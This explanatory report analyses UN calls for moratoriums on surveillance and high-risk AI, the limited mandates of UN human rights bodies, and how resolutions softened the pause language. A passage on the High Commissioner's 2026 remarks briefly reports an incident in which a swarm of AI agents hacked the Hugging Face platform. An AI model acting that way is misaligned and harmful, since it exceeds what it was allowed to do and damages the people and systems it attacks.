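# Why UN Calls to Pause a Technology Stay Non-Binding, and What This Means for Frontier AI

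## The UN calls for a pause and what makes a rule binding

Between June 2019 and September 2021, human rights officials and independent experts at the United Nations called at least four times for a moratorium (a temporary halt) on surveillance technology or on artificial intelligence (AI) that carries a high risk for human rights. No enforceable international pause followed. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief asked governments for agreed limits and outside checks on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at the time. The requests that the UN and the press reported did not include a pause.

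The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights is the organisation's chief human rights official and heads OHCHR, a permanent office in Geneva. The Human Rights Council is a separate body of 47 elected states that debates human rights and adopts resolutions on them. A special rapporteur is an unpaid independent expert whom the Council appoints to report on one subject or country. Only the Council consists of governments, and none of the four calls came from it. This is easy to miss because news headlines tend to call all three "the UN".

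### The calls of 2019 to 2021

The earliest of the four calls came from the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression (2019), then the American law professor David Kaye. On 25 June, Kaye called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of surveillance technology until states had rules in place that comply with human rights. The call covered tools for breaking into computers, phones and networks, as well as facial recognition. Kaye said states and others had used these products to monitor journalists, politicians, human rights advocates and even UN investigators. In Kaye's view, the trade was under no effective national or global control.

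The moratorium was a temporary measure within a longer programme that Kaye set out in a report to the Council (A/HRC/41/35). Kaye wanted states to create public procedures for approving and overseeing surveillance tools, tighten export controls, and give victims a legal remedy. He wanted companies to disclose their transfers, assess the effect on human rights, and avoid supplying states that could not guarantee compliance.

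Pauses on sale, transfer and use require different parties to act. A pause on sales applies to vendors and to the governments that license their exports. A pause on transfers is wider, because it also covers tools given as gifts or as part of a security assistance package. A pause on use applies to every police force and intelligence service that already owns the product, wherever it came from.

A year later, in a report to the Council on new technologies and peaceful protest (A/HRC/44/24), then High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet asked states to stop using facial recognition at peaceful assemblies until they had safeguards in place. The report also made a less noticed request for a moratorium on export licences for surveillance technology. OHCHR's *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021) records in a footnote that both Kaye and Bachelet had called for this. The request is narrower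 and more practical than a call to stop selling the technology, because governments already issue or refuse export licences.

Facial recognition is one form of what OHCHR calls remote biometric recognition, which identifies people at a distance by face, gait or voice. The software turns the feature into a digital representation, compares it with others in a database, and estimates the probability that two of them belong to the same person. Authorities increasingly run this comparison live on people in the street. Bachelet objected that the estimates can be wrong, and more often for some groups than for others. More accurate software would not address her second objection, which was that correct identification lets a state follow individuals through public space and so directly affects their freedom to assemble and speak.

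The third call came after a consortium of news organisations, working with Amnesty International, reported in July 2021 that government clients had used Pegasus against journalists, activists and politicians. Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is commercial spyware, which private firms sell mostly to governments for secretly reading and controlling a person's phone. In August, several special rapporteurs and the UN's working group on business and human rights jointly asked all states to impose a global moratorium on the sale and transfer of surveillance technology until robust regulation was in place. Unlike the moratorium Kaye had called for, this one did not cover use, so a government that had already bought Pegasus could have complied in full and kept using it.

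Bachelet's second report came a month later and is the broadest of the four. The Council had asked for it in a resolution that also told OHCHR to hold an expert seminar on AI and privacy. Besides spying, the report covers predictive policing, welfare administration, employee monitoring and the ranking of social media posts. Bachelet argued that it can take a long time to assess and address a technology's risks, and that people bear those risks in the meantime. She therefore said states should impose moratoriums on the use of potentially high-risk technology. Her example was live facial recognition at a distance (paragraph 45).

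Bachelet's closing recommendations split that request in two. She asked states to place a moratorium on the sale or use of any AI system that poses a high risk to human rights, and a separate one on the use of remote biometric recognition in public spaces. She addressed both requests only to states. Her recommendations to companies in the same document cover due diligence, transparency, workforce diversity and remedies for people they have harmed, but do not include a request to stop selling.

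| Date | Who called | On whom | Technology | What was to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | David Kaye, special rapporteur | States, with separate demands on companies | Surveillance tools of all kinds | Sale, transfer and use; export licences |
| June 2020 | Michelle Bachelet, High Commissioner | States | Facial recognition at peaceful assemblies | Use |
| June 2020 | Michelle Bachelet, High Commissioner | States | Surveillance technology | Export licences |
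| August 2021 | Special rapporteurs and a UN working group | All states | Surveillance technology, after Pegasus | Sale and transfer |
| September 2021 | Michelle Bachelet, High Commissioner | States | AI systems with a high risk for human rights | Sale and use |
| September 2021 | Michelle Bachelet, High Commissioner | States | Remote biometric recognition in public spaces | Use |

The scope of the calls changed considerably over two years, and it is hard to find one consistent demand in them that a willing government could have adopted. But each call is for a conditional moratorium, a pause that lasts until a stated condition is met, and the condition is always some version of "until safeguards are in place".

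### What the High Commissioner asked for in 2026

Volker Türk, an Austrian lawyer, succeeded Bachelet in 2022 and won another four-year term in July 2026 despite opposition from Russia and the United States, according to a Reuters story in The Nightly, *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. By 2026 he was describing AI in different terms from Bachelet's, warning that it could pose an "existential risk".

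Türk's office published a report on human rights and digital technologies on 18 June 2026. According to the summary in the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, the report sets out what international human rights law requires of states throughout the life of an AI system. Its central concept is human rights due diligence, a continuing process in which a government or company identifies the harm its system may do to people's rights, then prevents or reduces it. For the worst cases, the report refers to refraining from certain systems or prohibiting them. This wording describes a ban, because it sets no date or condition for allowing the systems again.

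Türk used much stronger language when he addressed the Council on 7 September. He said he shared the concern of industry insiders that advanced AI could pose an existential risk to humanity. He did not explain how it could do so. A spokeswoman for his office, quoted by The Nightly, mentioned failures that could disrupt critical infrastructure and democratic institutions. She also pointed to an incident in July in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face.

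In *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk’s Global Update*, published by the UN's Geneva office (UNOG), Türk proposed that "at a minimum" the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains should "come together around agreed red lines". He also asked for independent verification and closer collaboration on security within the industry. Katanich (2026), in *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’*, summarised this as a call for global safeguards, independent checks and agreed limits. The published extracts do not contain the word "moratorium".

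A week after the speech, on 14 September, Türk published an open letter to states and AI developers. According to UN News' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026), he wanted the countries where the leading companies are based to make companies report serious incidents, verify what AI models are capable of, and make human rights due diligence compulsory. He called voluntary self-regulation "nowhere near sufficient" and urged China and the United States in particular to align their approaches so that competition between them would not lower standards. An AFP dispatch, The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026), adds that he wanted states and companies to work out a plan for governing frontier models through multilateral forums, based on human rights law.

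Neither account mentions a request for a pause. The letter comes closest when it welcomes a proposal by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who had published an essay two days earlier arguing that the industry should "pace the frontier". The New Indian Express describes this as a coordinated slowdown in development. UN News describes it more mildly, as continued progress with enough time for safeguards, outside evaluation of models, and cooperation between companies and governments. On either description, a chief executive raised the question of speed, and the High Commissioner approved and added that governments also had to regulate.

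I think the change from "stop" to "report your incidents" is only partly a retreat, because some of what Türk asked for in 2026 is harder to deliver than a moratorium. A single government could have carried out almost everything in the earlier calls by refusing export licences or telling its police to switch off the cameras. Agreed red lines need several governments, including the United States and China, to settle on the same text, and independent verification needs someone with access to the companies' models. Incident reporting is a more modest request that one legislature could grant.

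The 2019 and 2021 calls also targeted a different kind of technology, a product that governments bought and used, often against their own citizens. The 2026 call targeted technology that a few private companies develop, and Türk complained that the world depended almost entirely on those companies to make the right choices.

### Pauses, bans and red lines

A moratorium is meant to be temporary, while a ban has no planned end. Bachelet called for both in a single recommendation in 2021. She asked states to ban AI applications that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law, even with safeguards. Her examples were governments that give their citizens a social score and software that sorts people into groups on discriminatory grounds. For high-risk applications that might become acceptable, she recommended a moratorium until safeguards were in place.

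A red line is a use or behaviour of a technology that is never to be allowed. Like a ban, it has no end date, but it usually covers only one act and leaves the rest of the technology unrestricted. For instance, a red line against AI systems copying themselves to other computers without permission would not stop anyone from training a larger model. A request for red lines is therefore no substitute for a request to pause, since a company can respect every red line and still develop as fast as it likes. A six-month pause, in turn, does not commit a company to any limits on what it builds afterwards.

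### Soft law and hard law

All of these limits can be binding or non-binding. Hard law consists of treaties, custom (a general practice that states follow because they believe the law requires it) and binding decisions. A state that breaches hard law is legally responsible. Soft law consists of resolutions, recommendations and declarations, which states are expected to consider but are not legally obliged to follow.

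OHCHR's 2021 text includes both binding obligations and non-binding recommendations, and it uses different verbs for them. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty, "requires" its parties to respect and ensure the rights in it, while the High Commissioner "recommends" that states impose moratoriums. A government does not break the law by ignoring that recommendation.

Its use of cameras may still break the law. Article 17 of the Covenant protects privacy, and OHCHR says any interference must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate purpose, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also be the least intrusive option available and leave the essence of the right intact. According to OHCHR, a rule that makes telecommunications companies store everyone's communications data indiscriminately fails this test outright. The calls for a pause are therefore non-binding but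 rest on binding law, so a sceptic could fairly ask what a moratorium would add.

A Dutch case that OHCHR cites suggests an answer. The Netherlands ran a welfare fraud detection system that let central and local authorities combine previously separate records on employment, housing, education, benefits and health insurance. The system targeted low-income and minority neighbourhoods. A court ended it because it infringed the right to privacy. The court did not need a moratorium because it could apply an existing, binding right. But somebody had to bring the case, and the ruling ended one system in one country after the authorities had already used it. A moratorium would stop the technology first and let it resume when the authorities have shown that it is lawful.

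### Two separate questions

People who ask why the UN's calls "did not work" are often asking both why a call has no legal force of its own and why states have not made it binding through a treaty or a national statute.

Whether a call has legal force of its own depends on the powers states have given to the High Commissioner, the special rapporteurs and the Council. The documents that set up those bodies define these powers.

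It is harder to explain why governments did not turn these calls into binding rules. Practically everything the High Commissioner and the rapporteurs recommend lacks legal force, including the advice that governments take, so this cannot by itself explain why they did not act on this advice. Governments also did not need the UN's permission to act. Parliaments can pass a pause into national law, licensing offices can stop issuing licences, and any group of willing states can sign a treaty.

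States have made such a conversion before, also on privacy. In 1948 the UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a resolution, which was not binding as a treaty would be. Its Article 12 says that nobody shall suffer arbitrary interference with their privacy. In 1966 the Assembly adopted the Covenant, whose Article 17 repeats the guarantee in nearly the same words, and in 1976 the Covenant came into force for the states that had ratified it. The conversion took 28 years. The oldest moratorium call is seven years old, so it is arguably still early, but that is little comfort to anyone who wants a moratorium, because a moratorium is meant to take effect before the slower rules are ready.

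There are four main possible explanations for why UN calls to pause a technology stay non-binding. The bodies that make the calls cannot order a pause. Governments want to keep the technology for themselves. The conditions attached to the calls are too vague to establish when a pause should begin or end. The companies that make the technology, and the states where they are based, stand to lose from a pause.

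## What UN human rights bodies are allowed to decide

None of the officials and experts who asked for a pause between 2019 and 2021 could have ordered one. The states that created their posts let them investigate, report, advise and criticise, but kept the power to make decisions. Legally, this fully explains why the calls were not binding, but it explains less well why no binding pause followed. Governments have also defied a court that can bind them, and states have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 in a forum where they can write treaties, without writing one.

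### Recommendations and decisions

The UN Charter, the organisation's founding treaty, gives the power to bind states almost entirely to the Security Council, which has 15 members. Under Article 25, all UN members agree to carry out the Council's decisions. Under Articles 10 to 14, the General Assembly, where all 193 members have a vote, may discuss nearly any subject and make recommendations. The Assembly's main power to bind states concerns money, since Article 17 obliges them to pay the share of UN expenses that it sets for them.

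Before the Security Council imposes sanctions, it must find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Nine members must vote in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto the decision. In 2004, resolution 1540 required every state to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other private groups, so the UN can order all states to control a technology. To do the same for spyware or facial recognition, the Security Council would have to treat trade in them as a threat to international peace.

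In 2011 the UN took two kinds of action against Libya within a few days. The Security Council issued a binding order for all states to stop supplying weapons, though it applied only to sales to Libya. The UN General Assembly's *Suspension of the rights of membership of the Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2011) suspended Libya's membership rights in the Human Rights Council, so Libya lost its vote in a body that makes recommendations.

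The High Commissioner's powers come from UN General Assembly resolution 48/141, *High Commissioner for the promotion and protection of all human rights* (1994). The High Commissioner works under the direction of the Secretary-General and must respect the sovereignty and domestic jurisdiction of states. The resolution's only clause on recommendations concerns advice to UN bodies. The High Commissioner may "engage in a dialogue" with governments and give technical help to those that ask for it. Bachelet's authority to tell states publicly to stop using a technology most plausibly comes from a broader clause about playing an active role in preventing violations from continuing. If a government ignores the advice, the High Commissioner can raise the matter again, criticise the government in public and mention it in an annual report. The resolution gives the High Commissioner no power to demand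 documents, inspect a police database or impose a penalty.

The Human Rights Council has more political weight because its members are governments, but its formal powers are similar. The UN General Assembly's Resolution 60/251, *Human Rights Council* (2006), made the Council a subsidiary organ of the Assembly that addresses violations and makes recommendations. The Council can also recommend to the Assembly how international law should develop, which is the closest it comes to making binding law. When a state ignores it, the Council can pass another resolution, hold a special session if a third of its members agree, or appoint investigators. *UN Human Rights Council once again navigates troubled waters* (Velez, 2026), published by the International Commission of Jurists, a legal advocacy group, reports that the Council adopted 37 resolutions at the session that ended in October 2026 and renewed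 investigations of Russia, Sudan and Venezuela. These investigations can collect evidence for trials years later, but they do not stop the conduct under investigation in the meantime.

The Council also examines the record of every UN member in turn, through the universal periodic review. The Assembly designed this as a cooperative exercise, and it works poorly when a government does not cooperate. ISHR's *HRC63* (2026), a joint statement published by the International Service for Human Rights, an advocacy group in Geneva, names Nicaragua and the United States as persistent cases of non-cooperation and calls for a dedicated debate about them. The only penalty in resolution 60/251 is suspension from the Council, which requires a two-thirds majority in the Assembly and "gross and systematic" violations. Suspension would be unlikely to apply to a government whose offence was continuing to use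 facial recognition cameras, and it cannot apply to the great majority of states, which are not Council members.

Special rapporteurs work under a code of conduct that the Council adopted in 2007 and under the resolution that creates or renews each post. They may collect information from anyone, write to governments about individual cases, and report to the Council, but they may visit a country only if its government agrees. A government that does not answer a rapporteur's letter risks little more than having the letter published without a reply. The UN Secretary-General's *Conclusions and recommendations of the special procedures* (2026), a yearly document, draws the Council's attention to the rapporteurs' work, but the Council does not vote on their recommendations. Kaye's call for a moratorium was therefore one expert's advice to states, and would have become the Council's position only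 if its members had put it in a resolution.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane, Moravcsik, Slaughter and Snidal, 2000) proposes three scales for assessing rules, whereas lawyers usually treat "binding" as a yes-or-no matter. Obligation is the degree to which a rule legally binds those it addresses. Precision is how unambiguously the rule defines what they must, may or must not do. Delegation is how much authority they have given third parties to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it, and perhaps make further rules.

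A rule can score high on one scale and low on another. The five scholars rate the US-Soviet arms control treaties high on obligation and precision but low on delegation, because the two governments policed each other and no court had authority over them. They rate the European Convention on Human Rights high on all three.

Bachelet's 2021 call on AI ranks near the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' scale of legal obligation. They place recommendations from a body without law-making authority just above texts that expressly deny any intention to bind.

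The call is more precise about some technologies than others. A police force knows whether it runs live facial recognition in public spaces, so it is fairly clear what the call asks it to stop. A ministry that uses software to rank benefit claims must first work out whether its system poses a "high risk" to human rights.

Bachelet delegated almost no authority in her call for a pause. She did not name anyone to decide which systems are high-risk or when safeguards are good enough. For biometric recognition in public, she called for a pause at least until "the authorities responsible" could demonstrate that they complied with privacy standards and that the technology had no serious accuracy or discrimination problems. She did not say to whom they should demonstrate this.

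If the Security Council had adopted Bachelet's recommendation word for word, every state would have had a legal duty to pause high-risk AI, but each would still have decided for itself what the duty covered. The lack of a stronger mandate therefore explains only part of why the calls failed.

### The binding duty behind the calls

A defender of the UN's approach could object that those calling for a pause did not need the power to create new obligations, because Article 17 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already protects privacy. If live facial recognition without safeguards breaches that article, using it is already illegal in every state that has ratified the Covenant, even if the person who points this out has no power to bind states.

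The Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, oversees the Covenant. People often confuse it with the Human Rights Council. The Committee questions governments about their periodic reports, publishes its interpretation of each article, and hears complaints from individuals. While a complaint is pending, it can ask the state to pause any action that would irreparably harm the person who complained.

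The complaints procedure covers only states that have accepted a separate protocol. The United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have not, and China has not ratified the Covenant itself. The Committee calls its findings "views" and expects states to act on them in good faith, but many governments treat them as advice. If a state does nothing, the Committee writes to it and publishes an assessment of its response. The Committee also has less time for this work than it used to. ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026) reports that it lost an entire session for the second year running. Across all ten UN treaty committees, cancellations took about 40% of scheduled meeting time in 2026 and delayed decisions on more than 100 individual complaints.

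Regional courts can go further than UN bodies, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a detained activist. Police found pictures of the protest online, identified Glukhin, and arrested him in the metro a week later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a one-person demonstration. Glukhin could not prove directly that the police had used facial recognition, because Russian law did not require them to record its use, but the European Court accepted that they had. It ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression, and awarded him €9,800 in damages.

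The judges said that states using this technology need detailed rules on its scope and strong safeguards against abuse, especially when they use it live. The UN's calls set a similar condition, but the High Commissioner only recommended a pause until safeguards exist, whereas the court found that a state had broken the law by going ahead without them. The European Convention also obliges states to carry out judgments against them, and a committee of governments supervises their compliance.

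Even so, *Glukhin* is a poor substitute for a moratorium. The judgment came almost four years after the arrest, concerned the use of facial recognition against one peaceful protester accused of a minor offence, and did not require Moscow to turn off its cameras. Russia had left the Convention by then, although the court could still rule on earlier events, and a 2022 Russian law barred carrying out new judgments from Strasbourg. The legal obligation was strong, the rule was reasonably precise and the court had real authority, but Russia had already decided not to comply. In a state that accepts the court's authority, the same reasoning could restrain the police considerably, so the route through privacy law is more useful to people in France or Poland than to those in Russia or China.

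### A forum that can write treaties

Governments tried moving a call for a pause on autonomous weapons to a body that can make binding law, which should help if a missing mandate is the main obstacle. In April 2013 Christof Heyns, a South African law professor and then the special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, reported to the UN Human Rights Council on "lethal autonomous robots", which choose and attack targets without further human intervention. He asked each state to declare a national moratorium on at least the testing, production, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use of these weapons until states agreed on an international framework.

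Heyns could not order a pause, and neither could Kaye six years later. But within months of Heyns's call, governments put autonomous weapons on the agenda of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members can add binding protocols on particular weapons. They had already used that power in 1995 to ban blinding laser weapons before armies had widely adopted them.

States began meeting informally on autonomous weapons in 2014, set up a group of government experts in 2016, and agreed on eleven guiding principles in 2019. In 2023 they told the experts to draft elements of an instrument but did not decide whether it would be binding. None of these steps included the moratorium that Heyns had wanted in the meantime.

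The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can stop an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. At the review conference in November 2026, Brazil and six other states proposed to open negotiations. Midway through the week the campaign group behind Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted that many governments in favour of binding rules. The treaty has 128 parties. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed how the text changed after that:

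| Stage of the conference | What states would agree to do |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" |
| Friday night | An instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
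| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, and parts of this account of a closed meeting are second-hand. Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the mention of prohibitions, and its chief delegate reportedly said Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Other coverage agrees on the result but differs on who was to blame. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, names Russia as the state that blocked formal negotiations, while CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak text to opposition from both Russia and the United States. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she conceded that one could see the glass as half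 empty.

The General Assembly can act without consensus. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 to hold its own consultations on autonomous weapons. But it can only make recommendations, so states that want a treaty face a choice between a forum where they can win the vote and one that can produce binding rules but where any opponent can block them.

They could also leave and write a treaty among themselves. Supporters of a landmine ban did this in 1997, after talks within the weapons convention disappointed them. Most countries joined, but Russia, China and the United States did not. The consensus rule explains why the convention produced so little in November, but removing it would not by itself have bound the governments that objected, because a treaty applies only to states that accept it.

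### Fewer visits and fewer reports

The states that renew the special rapporteurs' mandates have been cutting the resources for carrying them out. In March 2026 the Council extended ten thematic mandates for three years, including Kaye's former post on freedom of expression (UN Geneva, 2026). A month earlier, the Deputy High Commissioner had announced that savings from 2025 would continue. ISHR's *UN financial crisis*, which compiles official statements on the cuts, says that rapporteurs may make one country visit a year instead of two and that the expert working groups lose a third or more of their sessions. These groups include the one on business and human rights, which joined the 2021 call for a halt to spyware sales.

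The High Commissioner's office is shrinking too. For 2026, states abolished 117 of its posts, or 16.7% according to ISHR's *UN80 reform* (2026), and gave it $25.28 million less than the year before. A hiring freeze had already left nearly all of those posts empty, so the office immediately loses few current staff, but it can no longer fill the posts when money returns. In 2025, it had already substantially reduced its work on some subjects, including digital technology.

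Rapporteurs will also have fewer chances to address governments in New York, which weakens them because publicity is their only instrument. ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) describes a plan to cut the number of mandates reporting to each Assembly session by three to five a year, or nine to 15 over three sessions. The Assembly never formally adopted the plan. ISHR and its partners calculated that, by October, cuts to reporting and resources had affected about one in four thematic mandates.

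Most of these cuts came after the calls of 2019 to 2021, so they cannot explain why governments did not act on those calls. The cuts were caused by unpaid dues. ISHR's *HRC61* reports that by 30 March 2026 only 97 states had paid their contributions for the year, and the United States owed $2.19 billion, more than 95% of the shortfall. Dues are among the few things the Assembly can make compulsory, and each state owes an exact amount. Under the Charter, a member loses its vote in the Assembly only when its debt reaches two full years of contributions. The United States, the UN's largest contributor, has not paid on time despite a clear legal duty to do so.

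### Where the limits on these mandates come from

The calls were recommendations because those who made them had no mandate to impose a pause. They could do little but repeat the calls, and a government could ignore them without breaking any new rule. The missing mandate explains much less of what happened afterwards. Any legislature could have imposed a pause at home, and most states did follow one non-binding UN pause, on large-scale driftnet fishing in the 1990s.

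The General Assembly could not have given the High Commissioner the power to order a pause, because it does not have that power itself. To create that power, states would have to conclude a new treaty or amend the Charter, and an amendment needs ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The governments that would have to approve a stronger mandate are largely the ones whose police forces, intelligence services and exporters it would restrain. The existing mandates are weak mostly because these governments are reluctant to be bound.

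## How moratorium calls are reworded in UN resolutions

The Human Rights Council cannot order a pause, but it can ask every state for one if a majority of the members voting agree. In the main resolutions on privacy, digital technology and AI since 2019, neither the Council nor the General Assembly asked for a moratorium by name. Governments repeated much of what Kaye and Bachelet had written about the dangers, but left out their call for a moratorium or weakened it.

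### Reports instead of a pause

In September 2019, three months after Kaye's call, the Council adopted resolution 42/15 on privacy without taking up the moratorium. It instead requested a report on AI and privacy, which Bachelet published in 2021.

Governments treated Bachelet's report in much the same way. On 7 October 2021, about three weeks after the report was published, the Council adopted resolution 48/4, in which governments repeated that any interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate, and requested another report. The High Commissioner's office delivered it in 2022 and again recommended a moratorium, this time on the sale and use of surveillance systems such as hacking tools and biometric identification in public places.

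The Council addresses its requests for reports to UN staff, so it can be fairly sure they will be carried out. In 2023 alone, it requested three reports and an expert consultation. A government that wants to respond to a moratorium call without changing what its police do can easily support such a request, because the work falls on the High Commissioner's shrinking office and not on the government.

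| Date | Body and text | What states agreed to | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | Council, 42/15 | A seminar and a report on AI and privacy | None |
| October 2021 | Council, 48/4 | Interference with privacy must be lawful, necessary and proportionate; another report | None |
| July 2023 | Council, 53/29 | Some AI applications "present an unacceptable risk" | None |
| October 2023 | Council, 54/21 | Some applications "may not be compatible" with human rights law; states should "refrain" from surveillance that breaches their obligations | None |
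| March 2024 | Assembly, 78/265 | "Refrain from or cease the use" of AI that cannot comply with human rights law or poses undue risks | None |
| April 2025 | Council, 58/23 | "Refrain from or cease the use or transfer" of technologies, including spyware, that cannot comply | None |
| October 2026 | Council, 63/15 | Consider human rights when writing AI rules; rule out applications that do not respect them | None |
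| November 2026 | Assembly's Third Committee, draft resolution on human rights defenders | Condemnation of unlawful digital surveillance, including spyware | 167 to 4, with 8 abstentions |

### The two resolutions of 2023

A UN resolution opens with a preamble that gives background and reasons, followed by numbered operative paragraphs that contain the requests. Diplomats choose the opening verb of each paragraph carefully, because "calls upon" puts more pressure on a government than "encourages", and "notes" puts hardly any.

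The preamble of the UN Human Rights Council's resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), uses the phrase "unacceptable risk". The European Union's AI Act, which lawmakers were negotiating at the time, uses the same phrase for practices it prohibits, but in 53/29 the phrase has no consequences. None of the resolution's nine operative paragraphs begins with "calls upon states", and three assign work to the High Commissioner or OHCHR. The paragraph closest to a request "highlights" the need to pay attention to impact assessments, human oversight, discrimination and remedies.

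Groups that followed the negotiations were more positive. Global Partners Digital (2023), which gave the drafters written suggestions, described the discussion as moving "from diagnosis to a more substantive approach". ECNL's *UN HRC resolutions offer crucial safeguards for civil society* takes a similar view. Naming the safeguards was progress compared with commissioning another study, but supporting resolution 53/29 did not require a government to switch off any technology.

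Three months later the UN Human Rights Council adopted resolution 54/21, *Right to privacy in the digital age* (2023), which contains more direct requests. States acknowledged that some applications of surveillance technology, AI and biometrics "may not be compatible" with human rights law. Bachelet had asked for a ban on AI applications that are incompatible with that law. The Council named no such applications, and the word "may" leaves open whether any exist. States also agreed that remote biometric surveillance raises "serious concerns" about proportionality because it is highly intrusive and affects large numbers of people, but they did not ask anyone to stop using it.

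The request to refrain comes later in 54/21. It calls on states not to use surveillance technology "in a manner that is not compliant with international human rights obligations", including against journalists and human rights defenders. (In UN usage, a human rights defender is anyone who works peacefully for human rights, from a lawyer to a village activist.)

Suppose an interior ministry runs live facial recognition in railway stations. Under Bachelet's recommendation, it would switch the system off until the authorities had shown that it met her conditions on privacy, accuracy and discrimination. Under resolution 54/21, the ministry could leave the system running and ask its own lawyers whether this use complied with human rights law. They would probably say yes, since they are likely to have approved the system already. Anyone who disagreed would have to prove a breach while the system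 kept running, in a court if the country has one that will hear the case.

The request also adds little to the law. Article 17 of the Covenant already forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy, so the ministry would have the same duty without the clause. A pause would also stop potentially lawful uses until someone had checked them. The clause goes beyond existing law only by asking states to regulate the sale, transfer, use and export of surveillance technology, which Kaye had also wanted. However, the Council did not say how strict the rules should be, so a state could meet the request while approving nearly every application for an export licence.

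Elsewhere in 54/21, the UN Human Rights Council did call on states to design and operate digital or biometric identity programmes only after appropriate safeguards are in place. A conditional moratorium also puts safeguards before use. The resolution contains no such requirement for street cameras. One possible reason is that governments often plan identity programmes years ahead, whereas many police forces already had the cameras.

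### "Refrain from or cease"

In March 2024 the General Assembly used stronger language about AI in resolution 78/265, whose drafting the United States led. According to *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (Mishra, 2024), more than 120 other states backed the resolution and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Nover (2024) quotes a clause that states should "refrain from or cease" using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law, or that pose "undue risks" to human rights. The addition of "cease" is important because it applies to systems that a government already uses.

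Bachelet had used two similar tests separately in 2021, calling for a ban under the first and a moratorium under the second. The Assembly combined them in one sentence and attached the same non-binding request to both. It dropped Bachelet's reference to sales and replaced "high" risk with "undue" risk. The second change favours governments, because a ministry could admit that its system is high-risk and still maintain that the risk is justified.

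The resolution covers only non-military AI. ARTICLE 19, a group that campaigns for free expression, objected that blanket exemptions for national security and the military are inconsistent with international law. Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI* criticised the resolution for addressing human rights too briefly, particularly in relation to the UN's development goals. The signatories encouraged states to develop another AI resolution within the UN's human rights system.

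The UN Human Rights Council came closest to a pause in April 2025, in a resolution on human rights defenders. The revised draft of 28 March, *Human rights defenders and new and emerging technologies* (2025), called on states to refrain from or cease the "use or transfer" of certain technologies "unless and until" adequate safeguards were in place. It named AI applications and spyware. This amounts to a conditional moratorium, though the draft does not call it one. Bachelet had attached the same condition, in the same words "unless and until", to her own call. The Council adopted the resolution without a vote on 4 April, as resolution 58/23.

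The draft clause covers technologies that are "impossible to operate" in compliance with human rights law, and asks states to stop using them until there are adequate safeguards. But if compliance is impossible, no safeguard can be adequate. This contradiction probably comes from combining Bachelet's ban with her moratorium. The condition makes sense only for technologies that pose undue risks, and each state decides for itself which those are.

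Even supporters of resolution 58/23 describe the clause differently. *A digital milestone*, by Francia Baltazar and Paula Martins of the Association for Progressive Communications, a digital rights network, says it covers technologies that cannot be operated lawfully. ISHR's *HRC58* says it covers transfers of technologies to actors who are unlikely to operate them lawfully. Under the second reading, a state could keep its own spyware and simply screen its customers more carefully.

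Elsewhere in the same draft, states listed the targeted use of spyware against human rights defenders among measures that violate human rights, then added that such actions "may be incompatible" with human rights law.

The paragraph on biometrics is firmer. In 2023 states agreed to ensure that facial recognition did not enable "arbitrary or unlawful" surveillance, a test that again depends on a legal judgement. In 2025 they agreed to ensure that no public or private actor used it for mass surveillance. Baltazar and Martins call this a first for a UN resolution. "Mass surveillance" still needs a definition, but an outsider can count cameras and the people they scan more easily than establish that a government has broken the law.

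### How the Council reaches consensus

A small "core group" of states usually leads on a subject in the Council. Global Partners Digital lists Austria, Brazil, Denmark, Morocco, Singapore and South Korea as the core group for resolution 53/29. Norway leads on human rights defenders. The core group's diplomats write a first draft, discuss it with other delegations in informal meetings, revise it, and submit it with as many co-sponsors as they can find. Other states can propose written amendments, and any Council member can ask for a vote. If no member asks for a vote, the Council adopts the text without one.

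A government can join this consensus even if it disagrees with parts of the text. It can say in an "explanation of position" that it interprets a paragraph narrowly or does not support it. The United States routinely told the Assembly's human rights committee that such resolutions create no obligations under international law.

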